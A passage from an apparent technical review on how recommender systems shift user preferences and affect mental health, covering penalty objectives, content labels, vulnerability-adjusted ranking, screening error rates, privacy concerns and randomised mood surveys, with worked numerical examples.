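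- Natural preference shifts: the user's tastes develop as they would with a recommender that picks items at random. The ideal would be a user who could see and digest everything on the platform. Random selection is a practical substitute that at least takes the algorithm's steering away.

The distance from a baseline is:

D(baseline) = Σ E[v(t)·c(t) − v_base(t)·c(t)]

Both terms rate the same items, namely those the user chose from the new recommender's selections. The first term uses the preferences that the user has developed with that recommender, and the second uses the preferences that they would have had under the baseline. If the items please only the altered user, the distance is large. The full training objective subtracts two such distances:

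total engagement − n₁ × D(initial) − n₂ × D(random)

The weights n₁ and n₂ set the strength of the penalties. Multiplying out the brackets simplifies the expression to a weighted sum of three ratings of the same items, based on the user's present preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random feed. In the experiments, both weights were one third, so the three ratings counted equally.

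For example, suppose user preferences and items are directions, and the engagement value is the cosine of the angle between them. A reader starts at 0° and would drift to −20° with a random feed. One recommender moves the reader to 60° and shows items at 60°. The present reader rates these items at 1, the initial reader at 0.5 and the random-feed reader at 0.17, for a total of 1.67. Another recommender leaves the reader at 0° and shows items at 0°, which gives ratings of 1, 1 and 0.94, for a total of 2.94. Both recommenders get the same engagement from the present reader, but the second scores higher under the penalised objective.

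This is a penalty rather than a hard limit, so enough extra engagement can still pay for a large shift.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues simulated users so that they could look up the users' true preferences. These preferences are points on a circle, mostly near 130° at the start. They change according to an adapted economic model, in which users expect future feeds to resemble the current one and drift towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy. Users also choose more consistently near 80° and 270°, where b, the measure of consistency, peaks at 1 and 4 respectively. Consistent choosers produce more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving everyone to 270°. Carroll and colleagues say that they created this incentive on purpose and that real platforms may not always have it.

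The networks learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. Their estimates of the users' preferences were close to the best estimates possible with full knowledge of how the users worked.

To test the penalty separately from errors in the learned model, the researchers then trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users. The table gives the average total rating of the chosen items.

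| Recommender | Rated by present preferences (engagement) | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by random-feed preferences | Sum as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-term training produced the most engagement and the largest shifts. It drove users towards 270°, while a random feed let them drift the other way, towards 80°. Going by their original preferences, users of the unpenalised long-term recommender would have given the items they chose over the whole run a total rating of about zero. With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept users much closer to both baselines.

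The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the sum's improvement from 6.33 to 16.05 shows only that the training worked. Whether the users are better off depends on whether the baselines were good. Engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. This is a larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly lower engagement" suggests, and it would matter to a company that earns its money from engagement.

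For the penalised long-term recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. A true distance cannot be negative, but this measure falls below zero when users would have liked the items more under their initial preferences than they do under their current ones. The objective therefore rewards such recommendations. Carroll and colleagues warn that blindly minimising this distance would produce a system that works to keep people from changing.

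### Replacing preferences with mood

An engineer who wanted to use the method for depression could not just relabel the variables. The distance compares how much different versions of a person would enjoy the same items. If a feed deepened a reader's depression and left their tastes alone, its distance from initial preferences would be zero and it would incur no penalty. The engineer would need a new objective, such as:

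total clicks − n × Σ E[max(0, m(t) − m_base(t))]

Here m(t) is the severity of the user's depression and m_base(t) is what it would have been under the baseline. Carroll and colleagues penalise every departure from the baseline, because nobody can say in general whether moving from football to cycling is good or bad. This version is simpler in one respect. More severe depression is plainly worse, so the formula can count deterioration and ignore improvement. But someone has to choose n, and setting it at 50 means that the operator will accept one extra point of depression for one time step in exchange for 50 clicks.

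The choice rule is the harder problem. A preference for cycling almost by definition makes a person more likely to choose cycling articles. There is no comparable rule for what a depressed person will click on, and the same pattern of clicks may fit many moods. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem for preferences, because different beliefs about what someone likes can predict exactly the same choices. But when they gave the method a wrong choice rule, it predicted unseen clicks less accurately, and engineers with real data could use that as a warning. They would get no such warning about a model of mood because, as with Up-Next, the logs contain nothing to contradict it.

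### The baseline as a value judgement

The initial state is a poor baseline for a person who is already depressed. A rule that compares the user with that state would accept a feed that kept them depressed for years, even if they would otherwise have recovered. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot. The chatbot learns what a user called Charlie wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would then keep encouraging those patterns, although he might have come to question them later.

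The content of a random feed depends on what people upload. If a large share of a platform's posts were about self-harm, the random baseline would include a similar share, and a recommender could match that baseline without being safe.

The obvious alternative is to compare the feed with no recommender at all, but the designer then has to assume what people are like without one. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, make one such assumption explicit. Their users have an innate opinion, and they drift back towards it when they stop clicking. With the recommendation held constant, the long-run opinion of a user who always clicks is:

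η × innate opinion + (1 − η) × recommendation, where η = α / (1 − β)

In this formula, α is the weight of the innate opinion and β is the weight of the latest one. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, η is 0.5. A user who starts at −1, firmly against some proposal, and always clicks on articles at +1 ends up neutral at 0. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to −1. This return follows from the equations, which the paper tests only in numerical experiments. If depression worked this way, leaving the app would undo the harm, but otherwise the same baseline would give the wrong answer.

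Mathematics cannot settle which baseline is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing only the story in Bob's example, and none of the numbers, can make the influence seem desirable. They compare eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. They make the same criticism of the natural-shift baseline of 2022. Using it means giving up on helping people change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone, and it can still reward unwanted influence.

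They also test a hard constraint. In place of a price on shifts, it requires that preferences develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing:

P(path of preferences | π) = P(path of preferences | doing nothing)

In most of their examples, the only recommender that satisfied this and did as well as possible did nothing. Another proposal allows influence, provided that every version of the person, before and after the influence, would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. This too may leave inaction as the only option, for instance in Bob's case.

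A possible compromise is a tolerance that lets preferences move up to a fixed distance from the baseline, much as the depression constraint allows a small extra risk. Somebody would again have to set the figure. A single baseline may also not suit everyone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, which suggests that a baseline for adults might be wrong for a fifteen-year-old.

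### When the user model is wrong

The 2022 experiments also show how an error in the user model becomes an error in the constraint. In a further test, Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders on the learned user model instead of the true simulated users, then rated the results using both the model and the true simulated users.

| Long-term recommender trained on the learned model | Engagement: model's estimate | Engagement: truth | Random-feed rating: model's estimate | Random-feed rating: truth |
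|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.49 | 6.40 | 1.48 | −1.83 |
| With penalty | 5.78 | 5.48 | 4.41 | 4.43 |

For the recommender without a penalty, the model estimated engagement almost perfectly but got the sign of the safety measure wrong. If a regulator had required a random-feed rating above zero, the recommender would have passed on the model's estimate even though the true rating was negative.

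The model was better at ranking recommenders, correctly placing both penalised ones well above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues rely on this result when they argue that the method could work without direct observation of preferences. A penalty may need little more than a correct ranking to push training in the right direction, but a constraint with a fixed threshold needs the right level. The model was least reliable about the recommenders that most needed stopping. These results came from simulated users whose choice rule the designers knew and whose past data included many randomly chosen selections. Neither condition would hold for depression on an ordinary platform.

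### A model of compulsive use

Other researchers leave preferences aside and model the conflict between habit and intention. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, a three-page paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, borrow a model from computational neuroscience. For each action, the simulated user has a value Q, which is the long-run reward the user expects from it:

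Q = β × Q(goal-directed) + (1 − β) × Q(habitual)

The habitual part learns from the rewards that followed past actions. The goal-directed part plans ahead using a model of what each action leads to. In an invented example, opening the feed has a habitual value of 8 and a goal-directed value of 2, while going for a walk has values of 4 and 6. The score for each action is a weighted average of its two values, with weight β on the goal-directed one. At β = 0.25 the feed scores 6.5 and the walk 4.5, so the user opens the feed. At β = 0.75 the feed scores 3.5 and the walk 5.5, so the user goes for a walk. The user has the same knowledge in both cases, and only the balance between the two parts differs.

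The simulated user moves between states that include good health, short use, prolonged use and harmful after-effects. Short use can become prolonged use, with a probability of 50 per cent in the paper's example. The recommender has two modules. "PutIn" earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. "PutOut" earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. In the "paired-training" version, every interaction updates both modules.

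Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, comparing their designs with an aggressive recommender made of two PutIn modules. With the aggressive recommender, most simulated users for whom nearly all content was addictive ended up in addictive behaviour. Users for whom little content was addictive gradually left the platform, and few of either kind settled into moderate use. The PutIn–PutOut design produced more moderate use, but many users left over time. Slowing PutIn's learning helped, and paired training made moderate use more stable and substantially reduced addiction in all groups.

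The paper reports these findings in words, without effect sizes, so its claim that the design reduces addiction "without sacrificing engagement" is hard to assess. "Addicted" here means that a simulated user chooses short-term rewards too often, and Livella and colleagues state that the categories are not clinical diagnoses. The designers make a value judgement when they assign rewards to health and after-effects, because these rewards define which behaviour counts as best.

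The design has one practical advantage over a penalty on mood, because a platform can observe prolonged use. But prolonged use is a proxy for harm. A lonely person may spend three hours talking to friends, and another may feel worse after ten minutes.

*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier version of the model and considers a state hidden from the users themselves. More goal-directed users were less likely to become addicted. But when the researchers hid the healthy state from users by setting the probability of reaching it to zero, many more became addicted, even when planning had half the control. These users were software agents, but the result suggests a weakness in relying on people to regulate themselves, since they may not know that a healthier state is possible.

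### From simulated users to real ones

A simulation can cover years and compare feeds that would be too risky to deploy, but its results depend on its assumptions. Experiments on live platforms avoid many of those assumptions, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that they face company restrictions and short observation periods.

Some researchers use language models to try to make simulated users more lifelike. In one test of *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such agents received recommendations only for action and horror films and rated 500 randomly selected films along the way. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to rate the over-represented genres higher. This resembles the human tendency to like what is familiar, but the paper calls for further validation with other data. An agent trained on human writing may reproduce the pattern for different reasons than people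 do.

A recent experiment with real users shows that a platform can misjudge its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform meant to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. It assigned users to the campaign at random. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and use remained higher for several weeks afterwards. The experiment did not test Carroll and colleagues' model or examine users' mood.

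Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's earlier underestimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos. It had rarely shown them any, so it had collected little evidence to correct this estimate. The campaign provided that evidence, and the recommender used it to make the feed more engaging. The random assignment gives good grounds for believing that the campaign raised use. The evidence for the explanation is less direct because it comes from patterns in the platform's logs, although the continued effect after the videos lost their boost supports it.

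Carroll and colleagues' method would face the same difficulty, because its user model also learns from what earlier recommenders showed. They hope that real logs will come from many different policies and so include a wide enough range of recommendations. Before this campaign, the logs contained few celebrity videos for the users who turned out to want them, so a model trained on them would probably not have predicted that a bedtime reminder would keep people up.

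## Limiting harmful items: content labels and inferred vulnerability

Operators cannot observe their users' moods, but they know what is in their catalogues. Moderators or software can label each film, video or post, and the recommender can leave out the harmful ones or rank them lower. Because this rule applies to items rather than mental states, engineers can check the logs the same day to see whether the recommender followed it. The rule protects a person's mental health only if the labels identify the items that would harm that person.

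Some methods use the same content labels for every user. Others adjust the feed to each user's vulnerability, which brings back the original problem of estimating a hidden mental state.

### When the harmful items are outside the feed

Even if a platform removes every harmful item, its users can still find such items elsewhere. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) study what a recommender can do about this. The team, from Cornell, Meta and Northeastern University, includes Sarah Dean, who co-wrote the Up-Next analysis.

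In this model, the recommender never shows a harmful item. At each step the user either accepts a recommendation or rejects it and picks from everything available, on or off the platform. The model defines harm as the user picking a harmful item and does not cover the item's effect on the user.

As in the preference model of Carroll and colleagues, lists of numbers describe both users and items. An item v has the score exp(v·u), where u is the user's profile, so items that resemble the profile score higher. The two probabilities that matter are:

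probability of a click = S / (S + c)

probability of harm = (1 − probability of a click) × (total score of harmful items / total score of all items)

Here S is the total score of the recommended items, and a larger constant c makes rejection more likely. The recommender then maximises:

probability of a click − λ × probability of harm

The weight λ is the price of harm, so this is a penalty rather than a hard limit.

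If profiles never changed, the penalty would have no effect. For example, if harmful items make up 20 per cent of the total score, a feed with a 60 per cent chance of a click carries an 8 per cent chance of harm, while a feed with a 70 per cent chance of a click carries a 6 per cent chance. The most clickable feed is also the safest, so it remains the best choice at any value of λ. Chee and colleagues prove this and warn that a platform could add a harm penalty to its formula and keep recommending exactly what it did before.

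The picture changes when people's choices alter their profiles. In the model, the profile moves towards whatever the user picks:

u(t+1) = average of [β × u₀ + α × v(t) + (1 − α − β) × u(t)]

The average is over the items v(t) that the user might pick. The inherent profile u₀ pulls the user back with strength β, and each chosen item pulls with strength α, which can differ between harmful and harmless items.

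Suppose clips of motorcycle stunts get a click 70 per cent of the time but gradually raise the harmful share of the user's total score from 20 to 40 per cent. The chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. Clips about motorcycle repair get a click 65 per cent of the time and lower the harmful share to 10 per cent, so the chance of harm is 0.35 × 0.1, or 3.5 per cent. At λ = 1, the stunts score 0.58 and the repairs score 0.615. The recommender should therefore show the repairs, even though the stunts get more clicks and both kinds of clip are harmless in themselves.

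Chee and colleagues judge each policy by its long-run effect, at a stationary profile. This is a profile that stays where it is once the user reaches it, and it is a weighted average of the inherent profile and the items the user tends to pick. They prove that exactly one such profile exists, and that repeated calculation will find it, if every item satisfies:

‖v‖ < (1/6) × [√(‖u₀‖² + 12(α_NH + β) / (5 n d α_H)) − ‖u₀‖]

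The double bars denote a vector's length, n is the number of items, d is the number of entries in each vector, and α_H and α_NH are the pulls of harmful and harmless items. The condition is very strict. With the paper's experimental settings and an inherent profile of length 1, every item vector would have to be shorter than about 0.0004, and a user with that profile would be almost indifferent between all the items.

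The paper argues that engineers can always meet the condition by shrinking the item vectors and lengthening the inherent profile by the same factor, which leaves the initial scores unchanged. But a longer inherent profile also lowers the limit on the right-hand side, so with these settings the rescaling barely helps. Shorter item vectors would also change the profile less, making the simulated user less impressionable. Still, profiles can settle even when the condition fails, and in the experiments they always settled.

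Chee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the recommendations would move the point where the profile settles, and how that would affect both clicks and harm. Their algorithm then changes the recommendations in the direction that improves the objective. The settled profile has no explicit formula, so they get its slope from the implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus. The algorithm may stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. A simpler method is to choose the best recommendations for the current profile, calculate where the profile would settle, and repeat. This can end up arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because for a fixed profile the best recommendations are always the most clickable ones, whatever λ is.

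The experiments used profiles of users and films built from the MovieLens 25M ratings, with 100 users and the 100 most-rated films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The recommender showed one film at a time. With λ at 100, one percentage point of harm offset 100 percentage points of clicks.

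| Policy | Sci-Fi: clicks | Sci-Fi: harm | Fantasy: clicks | Fantasy: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 81.2% | 3.7% | 64.9% | 3.4% |
| Alternating method | 74.2% | 5.5% | 66.2% | 3.4% |
| Most clickable for the inherent profile | 74.9% | 5.4% | 60.3% | 4.0% |
| Random | 38.5% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 8.2% |

The gradient method had the best average objective in all five genres. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77 per cent is in the objective for science fiction, relative to random recommendations. Compared with recommending the most clickable films, which is a fairer baseline, the method reduced harm by about a third, from 5.4 to 3.7 per cent. The alternating method got more clicks in Fantasy, contrary to the paper's claim that the gradient method got more clicks and less harm than its rivals in every genre.

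The ratings came from real people, but all of their later behaviour was simulated with equations. The simulation also has no option to put the phone down. Simulated users who reject the feed always pick something else, possibly harmful, so the platform can reduce harm by holding their attention. That conclusion may hold for someone who would otherwise go to a pro-suicide forum, but not for someone who would otherwise go to sleep.

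### Adjusting the feed to the person

A film that most people enjoy may distress someone in a crisis. RankAid, a method from the Polytechnic University of Madrid, changes the ranking according to the user's condition. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, take the relevance scores of an existing recommender and adjust them as follows:

score = max(0, relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value)

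Relevance, vulnerability, risk and therapeutic value all run from 0 to 1. A user with a vulnerability of 0 gets the ordinary ranking.

The films came from the MovieLens 1M dataset. A language model instructed to act as an expert clinical psychologist used each film's title, genres and synopsis to assign its risk, therapeutic value and overall label. It labelled 18 per cent of the films harmful and 48 per cent therapeutic. The thriller *Copycat* got a risk of 0.7 and a therapeutic value of 0.3, while *Toy Story* got 0.05 and 0.85.

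Both weights, α and β, were 0.2 in the main experiment. For a user at maximum vulnerability, *Copycat* therefore loses 0.08 overall and *Toy Story* gains 0.16. If their original relevance scores were 0.9 and 0.6, they would end at 0.82 and 0.76, and *Copycat* would still rank higher. The formula does not exclude any film, but the simulation had enough therapeutic films with good relevance scores to push the harmful ones out of the top ten.

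| Vulnerability | Harmful films in top ten | Therapeutic films in top ten | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

NDCG is a standard measure of accuracy that is higher when the films a user rated highly are near the top of the list. The baseline, the same recommender without the adjustment, stayed at 9.2 per cent harmful films and an NDCG of 0.220 throughout. At maximum vulnerability, the adjustment reduced accuracy by about a third, though the paper calls the loss "slight".

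In this experiment, the researchers simulated vulnerability by raising it from 0 to 1, and assumed that other software would infer it in practice, for example from the language of a person's posts. Watching a film did not change a simulated user's vulnerability, so the experiment does not test the paper's claim that the feed supports "emotional de-escalation". The researchers also counted harmful films using labels from the language model that supplied the risk scores, so the count cannot reveal films that the model misjudged. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues conclude from their simulations that methods based on diversity or fairness are insufficient, but they compared RankAid only with the unadjusted recommender.

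A user can also state a sensitivity in words. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, work with conversational recommenders, which are chatbots that suggest films or games on request. They define 20 sensitivities for films, including gore, needles, harm to animals, and self-harm and suicide. The risk of a film for a user with a given sensitivity is:

risk = max[Σ(weight × severity) / (3 × Σ weight), trigger]

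The severities come from IMDb's parental guide, which rates five kinds of content from none (0) to severe (3). For the sensitivity to gore, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes a weight of 0.3. A film with moderate violence (2) and mildly frightening scenes (1) has a risk of 2.3 / 3.9, or 0.59, which is below the limit of 0.66. The trigger is 1 if DoesTheDogDie, a website where volunteers tag distressing content, lists a relevant tag for the film. A trigger of 1 raises the risk to 1 regardless of the parental guide's ratings. These tags matter most for suicide, because the parental guide has no category for it. The version for games uses age ratings and content descriptors from the American ratings board.

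Training has two stages. In the first, the language model learns from example lists in which software has removed every film above the limit and written a short explanation. In the second, the model produces its own lists. It earns a reward for naming films that people recommended in the original conversation and loses points for unsafe films, losing more for those near the top of the list. The finished system can still break the limit because the second stage penalizes unsafe films instead of removing them.

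In the film test, 35.1 per cent of GPT-5.2's top five recommendations exceeded the limit for the user's sensitivity, as did 44.5 per cent of GPT-4's. Rates for the other baselines, which included older conversational recommenders and retrieval systems built on language models, ranged from 35 to 54 per cent. A SafeCRS system built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 1.2 per cent. Its recommendations were of somewhat lower quality, as its top ten included 11.1 per cent of the films that people had recommended, compared with 13.8 per cent for GPT-5.2.

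A low violation rate can also come from recommending very little. In the games test, the language model Gemma 3 27B broke the rule in only 0.2 per cent of its top-five places, but it found fewer than 1 per cent of the games that people had recommended. Hao and colleagues point out that a system that rarely names a game in the catalogue has few chances to name an unsafe one.

The paper gives a history of self-harm as an example of what a recommender should infer, but it did not measure anyone's history. A language model read real Reddit conversations and assigned each one a sensitivity, and software then inserted a ready-made sentence expressing it. In one example, a person wanted films like *Manchester by the Sea*. The model assigned a sensitivity to portrayals of mental health, and the software added a request the person had not made, to avoid films that stigmatise mental illness. Sensitivity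 to self-harm and suicide accounts for 0.82 per cent of the assigned traits. At that rate it would appear in about ten of the 1,212 test conversations, too few to establish how well the system protects such users.

Hao and colleagues also had people check the data and the results. In a sample of 50 test cases, the assigned sensitivity fitted the conversation 93.3 per cent of the time. Only 74 per cent of the recommendations kept in the dataset as correct answers respected the constraint, although Hao and colleagues describe conflicts as rare. In a separate check of 150 outputs, human raters judged fewer than 0.5 per cent of the recommended films to be violations. The system seems good at following a plainly worded request, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that subtler hints spread over a long conversation remain a problem.

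RankAid and SafeCRS score films one at a time, so neither limits the total risk a person encounters over weeks of use. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes such a limit for behavioural health apps. The system would infer the user's emotional state from text, voice or self-reports, assign a harm score to each emotionally inappropriate action, and keep the expected total below a threshold d. The proposal is conceptual and leaves the choice of d to each application.

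### A guarantee about two buttons

Users can also label content themselves. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, viewers can press "Do not recommend" or "Report" while watching. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses this feedback to set a limit on unwanted videos, with a mathematical guarantee.

They define the risk of a list of recommendations as the share of its videos that the user flags. Their method, conformal risk control, removes videos below a cut-off score. It examines past data for n users and chooses the lowest cut-off for which:

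n/(n + 1) × average share flagged + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the target, such as 0.5 per cent. If 999 users flagged an average of 0.4 per cent of their lists, the left-hand side would be 0.4996 per cent, so the cut-off would pass. The added term allows for the limited sample size. The guarantee holds for any recommender, as long as future users resemble those in the sample and raising the cut-off never increases the risk.

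The guarantee covers the expected share of recommended videos that users would flag with one of those two buttons. It does not cover depression, mood, or a video that upsets someone who scrolls past without flagging it. It also holds only on average, so some users may flag far more than the target share.

The buttons capture only a small part of people's reactions. Only about 29 per cent of the users in the dataset flagged anything during the month. De Toni and colleagues analysed 7,601 of these users and found that more than 95 per cent flagged at most one video in a hundred. The researchers suggest that the buttons take too many taps and that people often skip a video they dislike instead. Watch time is not a good substitute, because users watched similar shares of flagged and unflagged videos.

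In the experiments, the method met or beat its targets, but removing videos left some lists too short. De Toni and colleagues filled the gaps with videos that the user had already seen and not flagged. At first this broke the guarantee, because people sometimes flagged a video on the second viewing. They restored the guarantee by reusing only videos that the user had watched for at least some time on the first viewing. Recall, the share of relevant videos that the system found, still fell.

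That repair could fail badly for a depressed user. If the user watches videos about hopelessness to the end and never presses a button, the system would add those videos to its stock of "safe" replacements to show again, and the share of flagged videos would stay at zero.

### Screening a hundred thousand users

RankAid needs a vulnerability score, which an operator might try to get by screening every user's behaviour for signs of depression. Suppose that 5 per cent of 100,000 users are depressed, and that the screening software flags 80 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and passes over 90 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). These figures are hypothetical, but they make the software about as accurate as the PHQ-9 questionnaire was among the clinic patients studied by Kroenke and colleagues.

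| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 13,500 people flagged, 4,000 (about 30 per cent) are depressed. The software wrongly flags only a tenth of the people without depression, but there are 19 times as many of them as people with depression.

At a stricter setting, with a specificity of 99 per cent and a sensitivity of 50 per cent, about 72 per cent of flagged users would be depressed, but the software would miss half of all depressed users. Rarer conditions are harder to flag reliably. For an acute crisis that affects 1 per cent of users, software with the original accuracy would produce 800 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so about 7 per cent of the flags would be correct.

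Repeating the test might not solve this. If the errors were independent from month to month, about 72 per cent of users without depression would get at least one false flag within a year. If the errors came from stable habits such as working night shifts, the same people would get false flags every month.

How much these errors matter depends on what the platform does with the flags. If it hides posts about depression from everyone it flags, about 2.4 people who aren't depressed lose the posts for each depressed user who does. For the benefit to outweigh the harm, hiding the posts would have to help each depressed user at least 2.4 times as much as it harms each of the others. Some depressed users would also lose posts that help them, such as those from people who have recovered, and the 1,000 depressed users who aren't flagged would keep the ordinary feed. The platform can accept far more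 false flags if it shows a link to a helpline instead of hiding posts, because most people can easily ignore a link.

The vulnerability score in RankAid's formula needs to measure how severe a user's depression is, not the probability that the user is depressed. If an operator who wanted a graded response entered the probability, 0.3, as the score, the person in a severe crisis and the night-shift worker would get the same adjustment, less than a third of the maximum.

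### Privacy and stigma

To find the 13,500, the operator would have to analyse the behaviour of all 100,000 users. This analysis can expose much more than mood. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) cites research in which people's digital traces on platforms revealed their emotions, substance use or sexual orientation.

Milton and Chancellor (2022), in *The Users Aren't Alright*, consider whether platforms could use existing methods for detecting depression and suicidal thoughts to make recommendations safer. They see this as a possible starting point but warn that it raises serious questions about privacy and data retention, and they encourage researchers to look for other strategies.

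Storing inferred vulnerabilities is a problem even if the operator means well. The SafeCRS model learns to output the sensitivity it has detected, the films it has removed and the reasons for removing them. Someone reading the logs of such a system could find a statement that a named customer is sensitive about self-harm. In the screening example, the operator would hold 9,500 false records of depression. The people wrongly recorded could not correct records they did not know about, but if the operator notified everyone it had flagged, seven in ten of the messages would be wrong.

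The feed may also reveal a user's inferred vulnerability. At maximum vulnerability, 97 per cent of RankAid's recommendations are therapeutic, and a colleague or parent who glances at the screen might guess why. Some users might stop looking for help if they learned that doing so would mark their account. These risks are plausible, but the experiments with RankAid and SafeCRS did not test them.

Asking people what they want to avoid is less intrusive than inferring it. A user who tells a chatbot "no films about suicide, please" has chosen to share a preference without having to reveal a diagnosis, and the operator can act on the request without deciding whether the person is ill. But this only works if people recognise what affects them badly and feel able to mention it, which may be hardest for those in the most trouble.

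### Recovery, repetition and combination

The main objection to all these methods is that an item's effect depends on who sees it, how often, and alongside what else. A video about living with depression may comfort one viewer and draw another deeper into the subject. Platforms most need to distinguish videos that support recovery from those that do harm, but the two kinds often use the same words.

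Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, found this mixture on TikTok. They used software to run 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. Half the accounts began with searches such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half with searches such as "depression help". Some accounts then watched mental health videos for longer, some skipped them, and some watched everything briefly. The 30 accounts received 8,727 recommendations in total.

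Mental health videos made up about 45 per cent of the daily feed for accounts that watched them for longer, whichever search the accounts had started with. Accounts that skipped them still got 11 to 13 per cent. Among the accounts that kept watching, those that had searched for help got more supportive than potentially harmful videos, while those whose search had expressed distress got more potentially harmful than supportive ones. Even the accounts that had searched for help got some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

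The audit also shows that the videos are hard to label. A language model sorted them, and a human annotator checked a sample of 100. The F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, was 64.5 per cent for harmful videos and 64.0 per cent for supportive ones. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the model would have missed about 35 of every 100 harmful videos, and about 35 of every 100 videos it called harmful would not have been harmful. Jamie and colleagues argue that such errors matter less when comparing groups of accounts that all use the same labels. In a filter, however, each error hides a useful video or lets a harmful one through.

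Among the videos labelled harmful, the largest groups were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning relentless encouragement to look on the bright side. Toxic positivity videos could easily be mistaken for support. Jamie and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to these milder kinds of video may also shape how people understand their symptoms and look for help. A limit on each item would not prevent this, since every video could individually fall within the limit.

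Milton and Chancellor give two examples of harmful product combinations from online shopping. In one, Amazon recommended two products together that have ordinary uses separately but serve as a method of suicide when combined. In the other, the recommendations beside a caffeine supplement were an appetite suppressant and a weight-loss supplement, a combination that could encourage someone with an eating disorder. Checking every combination in advance is impractical on a large site, since even a catalogue of 1,000 products contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

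These examples are evidence against item labels, but also against doing nothing. Milton and Chancellor describe a recommender's ability to adapt as a "double-edged sword" for people with mental illness. It can respond quickly when someone's needs change, but it can just as quickly recommend the means of self-harm. Their short position paper shows that a platform can cause harm by ignoring mental illness as well as by acting on it, but it is built on three examples and does not show how common such recommendations are.

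Better labels can address part of the objection. RankAid gives each film separate values for risk and therapeutic benefit, so a film about someone who survives a suicide attempt might get 0.8 for both. With equal weights, the two adjustments cancel out and the film keeps its place in the ranking. In SafeCRS, a suicide tag would exclude the same film for a user with that sensitivity. This is reasonable if the user asked to avoid the subject, but harder to defend if the software inferred the sensitivity. Jamie and colleagues recommend that platforms treat a search for help as relevant to safety when they rank videos. Platforms would then be using something the person deliberately typed, but they would still need a reliable way to identify supportive videos.

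Milton and Chancellor also ask whether some products, such as weight-loss supplements, should be eligible for recommendation at all. A shop could stop promoting them to everyone and still let customers search for them. This would prevent the harmful combinations without the shop having to list them or know who had an eating disorder. But customers who could use the products safely would no longer have them recommended, and the shop would have to decide which other categories to treat the same way.

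## Measuring mood with surveys and randomised experiments

A platform could ask users how they feel instead of inferring it from content labels and click models. One person's answer does not show what caused their mood, but a platform can randomly assign thousands of people to two versions of its feed and compare the average answers. Bereavements, new jobs and bad weeks at school then affect both groups about equally, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the feed.

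### A test with a limit

Suppose a platform wants to introduce a new ranking only if it does not make users more depressed on average. Before collecting any data, the platform would choose a validated questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9, and set the largest increase in average score it will accept. It would then randomly assign users to the old or the new ranking, send everyone the questionnaire before the change and again some weeks later, and compare the two groups' averages.

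Researchers usually express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person. If the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores is 5 points, a limit of 0.05 standard deviations allows the average to rise by a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 27. Even this small rise could mean that one user in twenty got worse by 5 points while nobody else changed.

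Detecting such a small difference takes many people:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

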